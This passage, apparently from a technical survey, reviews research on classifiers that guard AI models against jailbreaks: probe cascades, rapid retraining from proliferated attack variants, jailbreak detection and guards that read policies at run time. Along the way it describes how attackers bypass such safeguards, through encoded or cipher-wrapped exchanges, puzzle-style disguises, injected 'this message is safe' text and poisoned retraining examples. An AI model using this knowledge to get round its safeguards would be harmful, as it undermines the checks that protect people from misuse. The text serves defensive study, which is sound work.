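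A weakness of the cascade is that the larger classifier never checks an exchange unless the small one flags it. The researchers therefore set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in earlier tests, though this doesn't guarantee that it will flag attacks unlike those.

Their final system, Constitutional Classifiers++, uses a linear probe for the screening. For each token, the probe collects the protected model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, from all layers into one long list *ψ*<sub>*t*</sub>, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

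*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = *w* · *ψ*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*, *p*<sub>*t*</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*<sub>*t*</sub></sup>).

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant, and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful.

The protected model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, the sum takes one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

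Training the probe raises the same difficulty as training the output classifier. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless words and only one of them turn harmful later. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give those opening words a probability of about one half, although nothing in them is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues first average *z*<sub>*t*</sub> over 16 tokens, so that one odd word can't set off an alarm. They then give each position in the text a weight

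*a*<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/*τ*),

where *z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> is the averaged score and *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions where the probe sees no harm barely count, so it can call the opening words harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless conversation counts heavily, as it should, since a single alarm can stop an answer. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and the combination worked best.

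On a fixed collection of about 7,000 exchanges from human testers, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model in the Claude family, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe counts for 55% of an escalated exchange's score and the classifier for 45%.

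The probe uses almost no compute itself and forwards only about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls from 0.43 in the first cascade to about 0.055, a nearly eightfold reduction. Anthropic estimates that this adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The same safeguard adds a smaller percentage when the protected model takes more compute to run.

The probe makes updates a little more complicated. Its weights are fitted to one model's activations, so developers must train a new probe for each new model, whereas they can reuse a separate classifier across models. Still, the probe can learn from the same synthetic examples, and training it takes very little compute.

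### How strong is the evidence?

Cunningham and colleagues tested the designs with outside attackers who could earn up to $35,000. The table gives their results, with costs relative to the first-generation design.

| Design | Serious weaknesses | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
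| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers spent over 1,700 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak. The figures come from Anthropic, which employs all the researchers, ran the tests and sells the product.

Some of the differences in the table are based on very few discovered weaknesses. If the exchange classifier had been no better than the old design, testers would have found about four serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on average, and they would have found two or fewer about one time in five. The evidence is stronger for the three designs that read request and answer jointly when their results are combined. They had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design.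 The final system's advantage over the other two joint designs could easily be due to chance. The tests also differed because the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way.

The final system refused 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the first-generation design that the researchers rebuilt for comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop, 87%, because it compares the 0.05% with the first generation's original figure of 0.38%. That figure was an increase in refusals, measured in a small sample on an older system. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe. Its main improvement is that it needs far less compute for about the same level of protection, or perhaps a better one.

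The paid attackers found no universal jailbreak for the earlier cascade either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. So when paid attackers find none, that doesn't show that none exists, and the final system faced only about a third as many attempts as the earlier cascade.

Outside tests of earlier versions are also consistent with design being the problem. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), attacked several versions of the classifiers before and after release. They had more information than an ordinary attacker, including the classifiers' scores and details of the design. Anthropic could patch some of the weaknesses they found. But it restructured the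 safeguards in response to a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges in an encoded form, because a patch would have stopped only that attack. NIST (2025), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, confirms that the tests led to specific security improvements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

These tests took place before the final system existed, so they can't confirm its results. In its Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI says that it found weaknesses in every system it tested, but that for certain kinds of harmful request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do much of the searching, the hours that human testers spent without success are a weaker guide to how long a safeguard will hold.

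## Adapting to a new jailbreak from a few examples

AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a developer should expect someone to get past its classifier sooner or later. *Rapid Response* (Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer watch for successful attacks and update the classifier from a few observed examples before many people can use the attack. Peng and colleagues had reason to look for an alternative to stronger fixed defences, because outsiders had broken many published defences within hours of release.

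A classifier trained on only a few examples may block too little or too much. If a crossword gets the bookshop's chatbot to name the murderer in a novel, a classifier trained on that one crossword might learn to block only that crossword, everything about that novel, or all crosswords.

### Turning one attack into a thousand

Peng and colleagues solve this with jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model writes many variants of an observed attack. The model receives one successful jailbreak and a harmful request from a prepared list. It summarises the jailbreak's strategy, then writes a new prompt that uses the strategy to make that request. In the bookshop example, the model would receive the crossword and write similar crosswords for other novels. The researchers made up to 1,000 attempts for each strategy.

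The method deals with new forms of request but does little about new content, because the list contains harms the developer already recognises. For example, training the classifier on more crosswords about novels would not teach it to protect football scores.

Some of the variants are faulty. One was supposed to ask for instructions for a bomb but instead asked how to use household items to build a warning signal for community emergencies. A classifier trained on this as an example of an attack learns to block a harmless question.

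### Five ways to use the variants

The researchers compared five defences on RapidResponseBench, a benchmark they built for the purpose, with six families of attack and three target models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. They updated each defence using a few examples from each family, then tested it separately on more attacks from the same families and on variants it had not seen. They also measured the share of ordinary conversations that the updated system refused, using WildChat, a collection of real chats.

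| Method | What the developer does with the attacks and variants | What happens to a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | Has a language model write a search pattern for each one | The system blocks it if any pattern matches |
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains an existing guard further on them and on as many harmless prompts | The guard blocks it if its score exceeds the threshold |
| Classifier on embeddings | Turns each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and fits a simple classifier | The classifier blocks it if its score is too high |
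| Examples in the guard's prompt | Stores them without any training | The guard sees the five most similar stored attacks before it decides |
| Protective suffix | Has a language model write short reminders that stop the attack | The system adds a reminder written for a similar attack |

The guard was Llama Guard 2, an eight-billion-parameter safety classifier that read only the user's prompt in this test. Because it is a language model, it can follow instructions in the text it is supposed to judge. It blocked one of the six attacks completely until the researchers added a sentence to the attack saying that the message was safe.

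The first and last methods include a check against harmless prompts. If a text pattern also matches a harmless prompt, or fails to match the attack, the language model gets that feedback and tries again, up to five times. A reminder goes through similar rounds until it stops the attack without causing the model to refuse a harmless request.

### What one example achieved

Fine-tuning the guard worked best. With one example from each attack family, it cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same kinds of attack and more than 15 on the unseen variants.

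The difference between those two factors matters a lot to an attacker. If half of all attempts succeeded before the update, a 240-fold reduction would leave one success in 480 attempts, while a 15-fold reduction would leave one in 30. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 330 of them for an even chance of success in the first case and about 20 in the second.

Text patterns did well on the first test and worse on the second. Attacks of the same kind tend to share wording because their authors insert new requests into an old template, and a pattern that matches the template catches all of them. If an unseen variant keeps the strategy but changes the wording, the pattern misses it. The fine-tuned guard has learned from a thousand different wordings, so it can recognize what they have in common.

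Comparing the two tests therefore directly measures rigidity, or how much protection a defence loses when an attack changes its wording but keeps its purpose. By this measure, the fine-tuned guard is somewhat rigid too. A developer who ran only the first test would have had little reason to prefer the guard to the patterns, which cost far less to run.

### Keeping refusals down

A guard that has just trained on thousands of attacks will tend to give higher scores to everything, harmless prompts included. With the old threshold, it would refuse more of them. The researchers therefore moved the threshold after training so that the refusal rate stayed where it had been. If *s* and *s*′ are the scores before and after the update, and *τ* is the old threshold, the new threshold *τ*′ is the one for which

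share of harmless prompts with *s*′ > *τ*′ = share of harmless prompts with *s* > *τ*.

This makes the comparison fair, since a guard could otherwise lower the attack success rate just by refusing more. It also shows that the guard had learned to tell attacks from harmless prompts. Refusals on ordinary conversations still rose modestly. One likely reason is that the researchers set the threshold on the training data. A classifier usually gives lower scores to harmless prompts it has trained on than to new ones, so a threshold that suits the training prompts blocks slightly too many new ones.

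The adjustment holds only the average steady, so refusals can still rise for some groups, such as chemists.

### What the variants contributed

When trained only on the observed attacks, the guard still let through an average of 12% of attacks across the two tests. With 1,000 attempts at writing variants for each strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the observed attacks to make both training sets the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

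The other methods gained less from variants. Variants roughly halved the attack success rate against text patterns and against the classifier on embeddings. Without variants, the protective suffix did better than the guard or the text patterns, but adding more variants hardly improved it. A developer who can't generate variants, for example because a safety-trained model refuses to write them, might do better with a suffix.

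Using a stronger model to write variants also helped the guard. Moving from the weakest model (8 billion parameters) to the strongest (405 billion) reduced the attack success rate by about 40%, though not every step up brought an improvement. This gain is small compared with the ninefold reduction from having variants at all, and the other four methods barely benefited from a stronger model. It seems better to write many variants with a decent model than a few with an excellent one.

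All these figures are averages over six families and three models, but an attacker can pick the family that the update handled worst. An average of 1.3% could come from nearly 8% for one family and 0% for the other five.

### Attackers who react to the repair

The researchers chose the unseen variants themselves, before any defence existed. A real attacker would try different attacks against the repaired guard and keep the ones that worked. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the system responds may design attacks around it, and leave this for further research.

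Later evidence suggests that the worry is justified. Anthropic reports that government testers built an automated system that improves attacks step by step, which turned a fairly ineffective jailbreak into an effective universal one. This is much like proliferation, except that the attacker runs it and tests each variant against the live safeguard, while many of the developer's variants are guesses about what an attacker might try next.

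*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that its safeguards are sufficient. It proposes a more realistic test, which RapidResponseBench does not include. When a hired attacker finds a jailbreak, the developer edits it into several variations and gives each one to a different member of the attacking team. The attackers then start from something close to a working jailbreak while the developer keeps patching. The hypothetical developer patches every 24 hours, or sooner if one attacker has obtained as many answers as a real attacker could use in a day.

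The attacks in the benchmark also date from 2024 or earlier and mostly come from academic papers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen of the 28 disguise the request and the answer with a cipher. Proliferation handled ciphers poorly in 2024, and one of the published examples of a failed variant is in a number code. A current model would probably write such variants correctly, but the guard would still have to recognise a disguised request from the prompt alone. The exchange classifier of Cunningham and colleagues avoids this difficulty by reading the answer too.

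An automatic judge decided which attacks had succeeded. If it counted vague answers as harmful, the success rates before and after the update would both be too high. The ratio between them is less sensitive to such errors, as long as the judge made the same kinds of mistakes both times.

### Updating after every prompt

If one example is enough, a guard could in principle update itself as soon as it meets something strange. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tried this with a small guard of 137 million parameters, prompted by the needs of a toll-road company with a customer-service chatbot. Their guard converts each prompt into a list of numbers *f* and measures how far it lies from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data:

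*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*)).

Here *μ* is the average for one class, and Σ describes how much the training prompts vary in each direction, so a difference from the average counts for more in directions where they vary little. If the prompt is far from both averages, the system treats it as new and updates the guard.

The researchers tested this on ten types of attack. For each type, they fed in about 50 examples one at a time and measured how many of another 50 the guard caught. The guard reached its best result after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38). Larger Llama Guard models, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. Attacks that wrapped the request in a fixed template took very few updates, while attacks that encoded or translated it needed more.

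The updates appeared to have small side effects. The guard's F1 score on ordinary safe and unsafe prompts stayed at about 85%, changing by no more than 0.4 points, partly because the method changes only a small set of added weights. When the researchers retrained the whole guard, it caught every attack, but its F1 score on ordinary prompts fell to 80%.

These results support fast updating less strongly than they appear to. The 50 test attacks used the same disguise as the examples, so the experiment corresponds to the easier of the two tests in RapidResponseBench. Yang and colleagues also measured side effects only on prompts in ordinary language, and every strange prompt in their data was an attack. A guard could therefore have scored perfectly by learning to block all encoded text and program code, which would have made it useless to programmers.

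The novelty detector also raises false alarms. Its published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 33 of 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. In a service with a million ordinary requests, that would be about 35,000 false alarms, far more than the number of real attacks. If the guard learned to treat each of those prompts as an attack, it would increasingly block ordinary requests. A person or another program therefore has to confirm an attack before the guard learns from it.

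### Noticing that an attack has succeeded

Rapid response can begin only once the developer knows about an attack. The benchmark supplies the examples, but in practice, noticing an attack that the classifier missed may be the hardest part.

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week on its own decisions, treating those decisions as correct. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this reduced the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% and worked as well as having people label every request.

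A detector can improve by training on its own labels when attacks change slowly. This week's attacks then resemble last week's closely enough for the detector to catch most of them, and training on those prepares it for the next small change. The method fails on a completely new attack, because the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that mistake.

For such cases, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests what a prompt can do. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, attaches the jailbreak to known harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them. If the model does, the prompt is a working jailbreak, however unfamiliar it looks. The monitor found some new attacks that the retrained detector missed, but it was less accurate overall. At a false positive rate of 1% for both, the monitor missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the detector missed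 0.2%. The researchers therefore suggest using the monitor to alert human analysts rather than to retrain the detector automatically.

This monitor suits rapid response because it finds the reusable attacks that do the most damage. It would miss a jailbreak that works for only one question. The data also contain only human-written attacks from 2023, and the researchers assume that attackers do not know about the monitor or try to evade it. Jailbreaks are much less likely to change slowly when an attacker has a program that generates new versions.

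The examples may also be untrustworthy. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that poisoned examples can make the retrained guard fail badly on a subject the attacker chooses.

### Rapid response in Anthropic's safeguards

Anthropic, which had helped fund the research, made rapid response part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. It first applied these stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, to keep the model from helping people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes proliferation as one way to reinforce the classifiers within days to weeks of discovering a jailbreak. A later Anthropic risk report still lists rapid response among the protections.

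Anthropic learns about jailbreaks in several ways. Slower, more accurate classifiers scan conversations afterwards, and outside firms search public forums and black markets. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also describes rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for people who report universal jailbreaks. If a skilled tester needs about 50 hours to find a good one, the top reward is $520 an hour. This should attract people who would otherwise publish a jailbreak for fun, though perhaps not those who could sell it for more.

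Monitoring can also fail for reasons unrelated to clever attacks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the blocking classifiers did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report and had not noticed it earlier. Better training data would not have helped, since the classifiers were not running on this traffic.

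The safeguards report includes a test of proliferation on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked earlier classifiers. Anthropic split the prompts by date, generated variants of the earlier half and trained on them. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This test is more realistic than RapidResponseBench in one respect, because the later attacks were written by people trying to beat a classifier, not selected as variants by researchers. But it is easier in another, because the earlier half contained about 8,000 prompts. The result is therefore weak evidence about learning from a single example. The attackers also never faced the retrained classifier, so they could not react to it, and many of them probably kept using methods they had already tried.

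Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took another one to two hours. Putting it into service could take days, and Anthropic expects that it can often complete such a response in 1 to 10 days. Because training and evaluation together take less than three hours, a faster training method would hardly shorten the exposure window. A developer could shorten it more by noticing attacks, deciding what to do and installing the new version faster.

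The repair raised the share of GPQA biology questions that the classifier blocked by mistake from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks that adding more harmless examples from advanced biology would probably correct this. That seems plausible, since a longer list of allowed topics had reduced mistaken blocks before, but the report gives no results for it. Writing and testing those examples would also make the repair take longer.

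New training data alone is not enough to stop some attacks. Anthropic allows weeks to months to respond to these, because it may have to design a new defence, as it did after the jailbreak that hid exchanges in an encoded form.

Anthropic expected, based on judgement rather than measurement, that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. For this to hold, if each such jailbreak stayed usable for five days, a new one could appear only every 25 to 50 days. If repairs took ten days, the interval would have to be 50 to 100 days. Whether this is tolerable depends on how much harm someone can do while a jailbreak still works.

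Anthropic expected a further reduction in risk because most jailbreaks it had seen made the model's answers worse. That may no longer hold, since *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reports little loss of quality in newer models. If so, an attacker who gets through during the exposure window would receive answers of nearly full quality, and each day a repair takes would add more risk than Anthropic assumed in 2025.

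## Classifiers that read the policy at run time

Developers normally teach a classifier a new rule by training it on examples. If the classifier instead reads its rules along with each message, developers can forbid something new by editing the rules, without retraining the classifier.

### One message, two policies

An ordinary classifier *f* works out its verdict *y* from the message *x* alone:

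*y* = *f*(*x*).

A classifier that reads its policy at run time, meaning while it is in use, has a second input. This is the policy *P*, a list of rules in ordinary language:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *P*), where *P* = {*r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>*n*</sub>}.

Suppose the bookshop's chatbot is about to tell a customer, "The home side won 2–1." The shop's policy has one rule, "Do not reveal how a novel ends", so the classifier allows the sentence. The shop then adds a second rule, "Do not reveal the final score of a match." The classifier should now block the same sentence. If the shop stops selling recordings of matches, it can delete the second rule, and the classifier should allow the sentence again.

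The constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers is a list of rules, but the classifiers are trained on examples that a model wrote from it and don't read the constitution itself. A developer can set a different threshold for each request, which makes a classifier stricter or more lenient but doesn't change what it looks for.

Businesses need this flexibility for reasons unrelated to weapons. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions a case in which Air Canada was held responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered customers. The usual lists of harmful content don't cover refunds. A medical service may also need to allow anatomical terms that another service would block.

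### Why pasting in a policy often fails

Many guards are language models, so a developer could add new rules to their instructions. Hoover and colleagues tried this with five existing guards on DynaBench, their collection of conversations between customers and business chatbots. The training set has rules such as "Do not give discounts", and the 543 test conversations use different ones. Llama Guard 3, a later version of the guard used in the rapid-response tests, scored an F1 of 13.1 out of 100, and the best of the five scored 51.1. Qwen3-8B, a general language model not specifically trained as a guard, scored 60.7.

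According to *SingGuard* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026), a guard trained under one policy can learn to link surface features of a message to a fixed label. If the policy *P* is the same in every training example, a guard can fit the data just as well without reading *P*. A guard that ignores *P* has learned *f*(*x*), so new rules in its instructions may have little effect.

In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) wrote five policies for image guards, from very permissive to very strict, and had people label the same images under each. They fine-tuned a model on the most permissive policy, which allowed every image, and it learned to call everything safe. It therefore scored 100 under that policy and 0 under the other four.

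That is an extreme case, since every training example had the same label. But QwenGuard-7B, an existing guard, had a similar problem. It scored 84.6 on the benchmark that accompanies its training data but averaged 32.8 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for a general model of the same size.

### Relabelling under altered rules

The remedy is to train the guard on the same content under different rules, labeling the content according to each set of rules. Bai and colleagues used this method to train SingGuard, a family of text and image guards from the Chinese company Ant Group. The table shows the method applied to the chatbot's sentence about a match played last month.

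| Rule shown to the guard | Correct label for "The home side won 2–1" |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal final scores | Unsafe |
| Do not reveal final scores from the past week | Safe |
| Do not reveal final scores, except for matches already shown on television (this one was) | Safe |
| Do not reveal how a novel ends | Safe |
| Do not discuss sport | Unsafe |

A guard that looks only at the sentence cannot get all five right. Bai and colleagues broaden or narrow existing rules, add exemptions, and change what evidence a rule requires. They also have a language model invent rules outside their usual categories, and other models check that each rule is general and fits the label. They vary the wording, order and number of the rules in the training data so that the guard can't rely on a familiar title or position.

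SingGuard can give a verdict immediately or first check the rules one by one in writing. A guard trained to state a verdict before its reasons may produce reasons that only justify that verdict. In a final stage of training, the researchers therefore rewarded correct final answers but excluded the opening verdict from the update. This way, training could reinforce written reasoning that corrected a wrong opening verdict.

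They tested the guard on 2,000 cases, 500 of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for SingGuard with written reasoning and for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model.

| Usual status of the content | Status under the rules shown | General model | SingGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | 52.4 | 75.8 |
| Allowed | Allowed | 94.4 | 91.6 |
| Forbidden | Allowed | 73.8 | 72.2 |
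| Allowed | Forbidden | 38.0 | 57.0 |
| Average | | 64.7 | 74.2 |

SingGuard's advantage over the general model comes entirely from catching more forbidden content. It was slightly worse at letting allowed content through, including content that the new rules had just permitted. For a new threat, the most important case is content that a new rule forbids, and SingGuard still missed 43% of it.

It also blocked 8.4% of content that was harmless under both sets of rules, while the final system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of real traffic. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the SingGuard test deliberately includes misleading rules and most real traffic is easy to classify. Even so, a guard would have to make far fewer mistakes than this before a developer could let it block a popular chatbot's answers on its own.

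### What labelled examples still do better

Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on 40,000 policies. To build them, they wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded these to 5,000 with language models and combined the rules into policies. GPT-4o then labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models are most reliable that way. DynaGuard has to check a conversation against the whole policy at once and report whether the chatbot broke any rule.

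The largest version, with eight billion parameters, scored 73.1 on DynaBench with written reasoning and 72.5 without it. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 70.1.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different data to see where these gains came from. The table shows its F1 scores on WildGuard, a test of familiar kinds of harm, and on DynaBench.

| Training data | Familiar harms | Unseen rules |
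|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Labelled examples of familiar harms | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Both, with more examples in total | 74.5 | 71.8 |

Labelled examples were clearly better for familiar harms but helped little with new rules. Mixing the two kinds of data gave a compromise that was best at neither. The finished DynaGuard shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. It averaged 81.1 on the six safety tests, while GuardReasoner-8B, the strongest fixed guard, averaged 81.5, although DynaGuard's abstract claims that it detects traditional harms better than fixed guards do. A developer who has thousands of examples of a stable threat should therefore probably train an ordinary classifier on them.

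OpenAI gives similar advice about gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models it released in October 2025 for anyone to download. The models reason about a supplied policy before labelling a text. According to TechInformed, they were more accurate than gpt-5-thinking, a general reasoning model, on OpenAI's internal test with several policies at once. But OpenAI says in its *Technical Report* (2025) that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still do better, and that the new models need a lot of time and computing power. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends them when a developer has too few examples, the subject is too subtle for a small classifier, or good labels matter more than speed.

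OpenAI uses this approach itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* reports that an internal model called Safety Reasoner lets the company update policies in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. A policy in this form is also easy to share. In March 2026, OpenAI published rules for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens*.

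### Checking that the guard uses the rule

A guard can score well on unseen rules without basing its verdicts on them, because some conversations, such as one in which a chatbot insults a customer, look bad under almost any policy. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) tested for this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting that rule and leaving the others in place, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict to "safe" in only 36% of cases.

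Qwen3-4B scored 64%, and a version that reasons in writing scored 82%. The comparison may make Qwen3-4B look better than it is, because it flags few violations to begin with, and a model that calls nearly everything safe will also call a conversation safe once the rule is removed. DynaGuard's 36% is still a bad result. It suggests that even after training on 40,000 policies, a guard can rely on what it learned to treat as bad behaviour rather than on the policy it is given.

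Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should make no difference, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. They were building a competing guard, so they had an interest in finding such faults, but the tests are simple enough for any developer to repeat.

Long policies cause a further difficulty. Suppose a guard wrongly sees a violation of any given rule with probability *ε*, independently for each of *K* rules. It then blocks a harmless conversation with probability

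1 − (1 − *ε*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

If *ε* is 1%, a guard applying a policy of 14 rules, about the average in DynaBench's test set, would mistakenly block 13% of harmless conversations. With the longest policy in the set, which has 91 rules, it would block 60%. Real errors are not independent, and a guard may do better by reading the rules together, but a developer who adds a rule for every new worry should expect more mistaken blocks.

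### The cost in time

Written reasoning is slow because the guard produces it one token at a time. SingGuard took 7.28 seconds per case with full reasoning and 0.43 seconds with an immediate verdict. A seven-second delay is too long for an output classifier that judges an answer after each token.

SingGuard's compromise is to reason only when it is unsure. It compares the probabilities it gives to its two possible opening verdicts:

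*s* = *p*(chosen verdict) / (*p*(safe) + *p*(unsafe)).

If *s* reaches a set level, the guard gives its immediate verdict. Otherwise it reasons through the rules first. This took 0.67 seconds on average and gave 73.8% accuracy on the changed-rules test, compared with 72.0% for immediate verdicts alone and 74.2% for full reasoning. If reasoning takes about as long in uncertain cases as in the rest, the guard used it in at most 9% of all cases. This method fails when the guard is confident but wrong, which can happen when a new rule forbids something that has always looked harmless.

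A staged system has the same weakness. A developer might use a fast first stage to select conversations for a slower guard model that reads the policy. But if the first stage has been trained to pass on only conversations about biology and hacking, a new rule about football scores will have no effect, because no conversation about football will reach the guard model. The first stage has to read the policy too, or pass on a broad enough range of topics to include the new one.

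Li and colleagues tried to keep the reasoning but make it shorter. Their Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG) learns from a larger model that writes out what the user seems to want, which rules apply, and the verdict. LPG replaces the first two parts with ten steps that produce no words. At each step, it takes the list of numbers *h*<sub>*t*</sub> that it has just computed internally, transforms it, and feeds the result back in where the next word would normally go:

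*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = Proj(*h*<sub>*t*</sub>).

Here *e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> is the next input, and Proj is a transformation learned in training. LPG then writes only the verdict and the numbers of any broken rules, so an auditor can see which rule it applied but can't read its reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on two tests and average time per case, all measured on the same type of hardware. The DynaBench test includes shuffled policies and policies with the violated rule removed.

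| Guard | GuardSet-X | Altered DynaBench | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 63.1% | 238 ms |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8,383 ms |
| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 232 ms |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1,296 ms |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 748 ms |

LPG's published accuracy of 84.5% is the average of its two results. The "11 times faster" figure compares LPG with the Qwen model that writes out its reasoning, but LPG was about three times slower than DynaGuard-4B.

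The average also obscures how much LPG's lead varied between the tests. LPG was trained on other examples from GuardSet-X, which may explain much of its lead there. On the altered DynaBench, where both guards had trained on related data, it beat DynaGuard-8B by less than half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. More convincing evidence for the method comes from comparing versions of LPG on DynaBench. Accuracy was 68.1% without the ten wordless steps and 72.2% with them, and writing out the reasoning added only about one more point while making the delay nearly five times as long.

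In *Jev-Guard*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) saved more time with a guard that generates no text. It checks the actions of AI agents against policies stored in a tree, which has branches for content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance and 73 endpoints, each with its own rules. The guard chooses a branch at each level until it reaches an endpoint, then judges the action under the rules there. It was correct in 93.72% of 7,033 cases. The judgement took 58 milliseconds, which Hu and colleagues report as a mean in one place and a median in another. A full review, which includes the search through the tree and a separate permission check, averaged 240 milliseconds.

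The high accuracy was measured on kinds of task that the guard had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how well the guard would apply new policies. Reading only one endpoint's rules may also make the guard less accurate. On 86 cases with safety labels, it was right 66% of the time when it used the tree and 79% when it read all 73 sets of rules, which took three and a half times as long. The sample is small, but the guard labelled 27 of 50 unsafe cases as safe with the tree and 11 with the full set.

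### Edits that do not take effect

Hu and colleagues also edited the policies without changing the guard. These tests are the most relevant to flexibility because they show whether editing a policy immediately changes the guard's verdict.

One test shortened the time a company may keep data from 90 days to 30. The guard has two outputs, the first either "compliant" or "violation" and the second either "safe" or "unsafe". For six actions that the new limit forbade, the second output correctly changed to "unsafe", but the first stayed "compliant". Across all 30 actions affected by edited rules, the first output was right both before and after the edit for 21, and the second for all 30. However, the second output was also wrong for 6 of 30 actions that the edits did not affect.

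Changes to the categories often failed too. When the researchers split a category into finer ones, the guard misclassified all four cases that depended on the split. Reversing the order of the categories, which doesn't change their meaning, cut correct answers from 23 of 24 to 18. These samples are small, but they show why a developer has to test an edited policy both on cases the edit should change and on cases it shouldn't. Editing the text removes the roughly half hour of training that Anthropic reported for a repair, but not the hour or two of evaluation.

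Vague wording makes matters worse. The rule "Do not reveal scores" doesn't make clear whether the chatbot may give a half-time score or the result of a famous 1966 final, so a guard may decide differently from one conversation to the next. Bai and colleagues warn that ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting rules can lead to inconsistent verdicts. The DynaBench scores probably understate this problem, because Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules while building their data, and a developer writing a rule during an emergency won't have time to do that.

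### New forms and deliberate attacks

A policy-reading guard can act on a new threat only after someone has noticed and described it, so it does not shorten the part of the exposure window before discovery.

A written policy is also better suited to new content than to new forms. The bookshop's first rule already covers the crossword that gives away the murderer. Adding "including in crosswords" may help if the guard can solve them, but the next customer can ask for an acrostic. If the developer forbade every kind of word puzzle, the guard would block customers who only want a puzzle. Training on many variants of an observed attack seems more promising for new forms.

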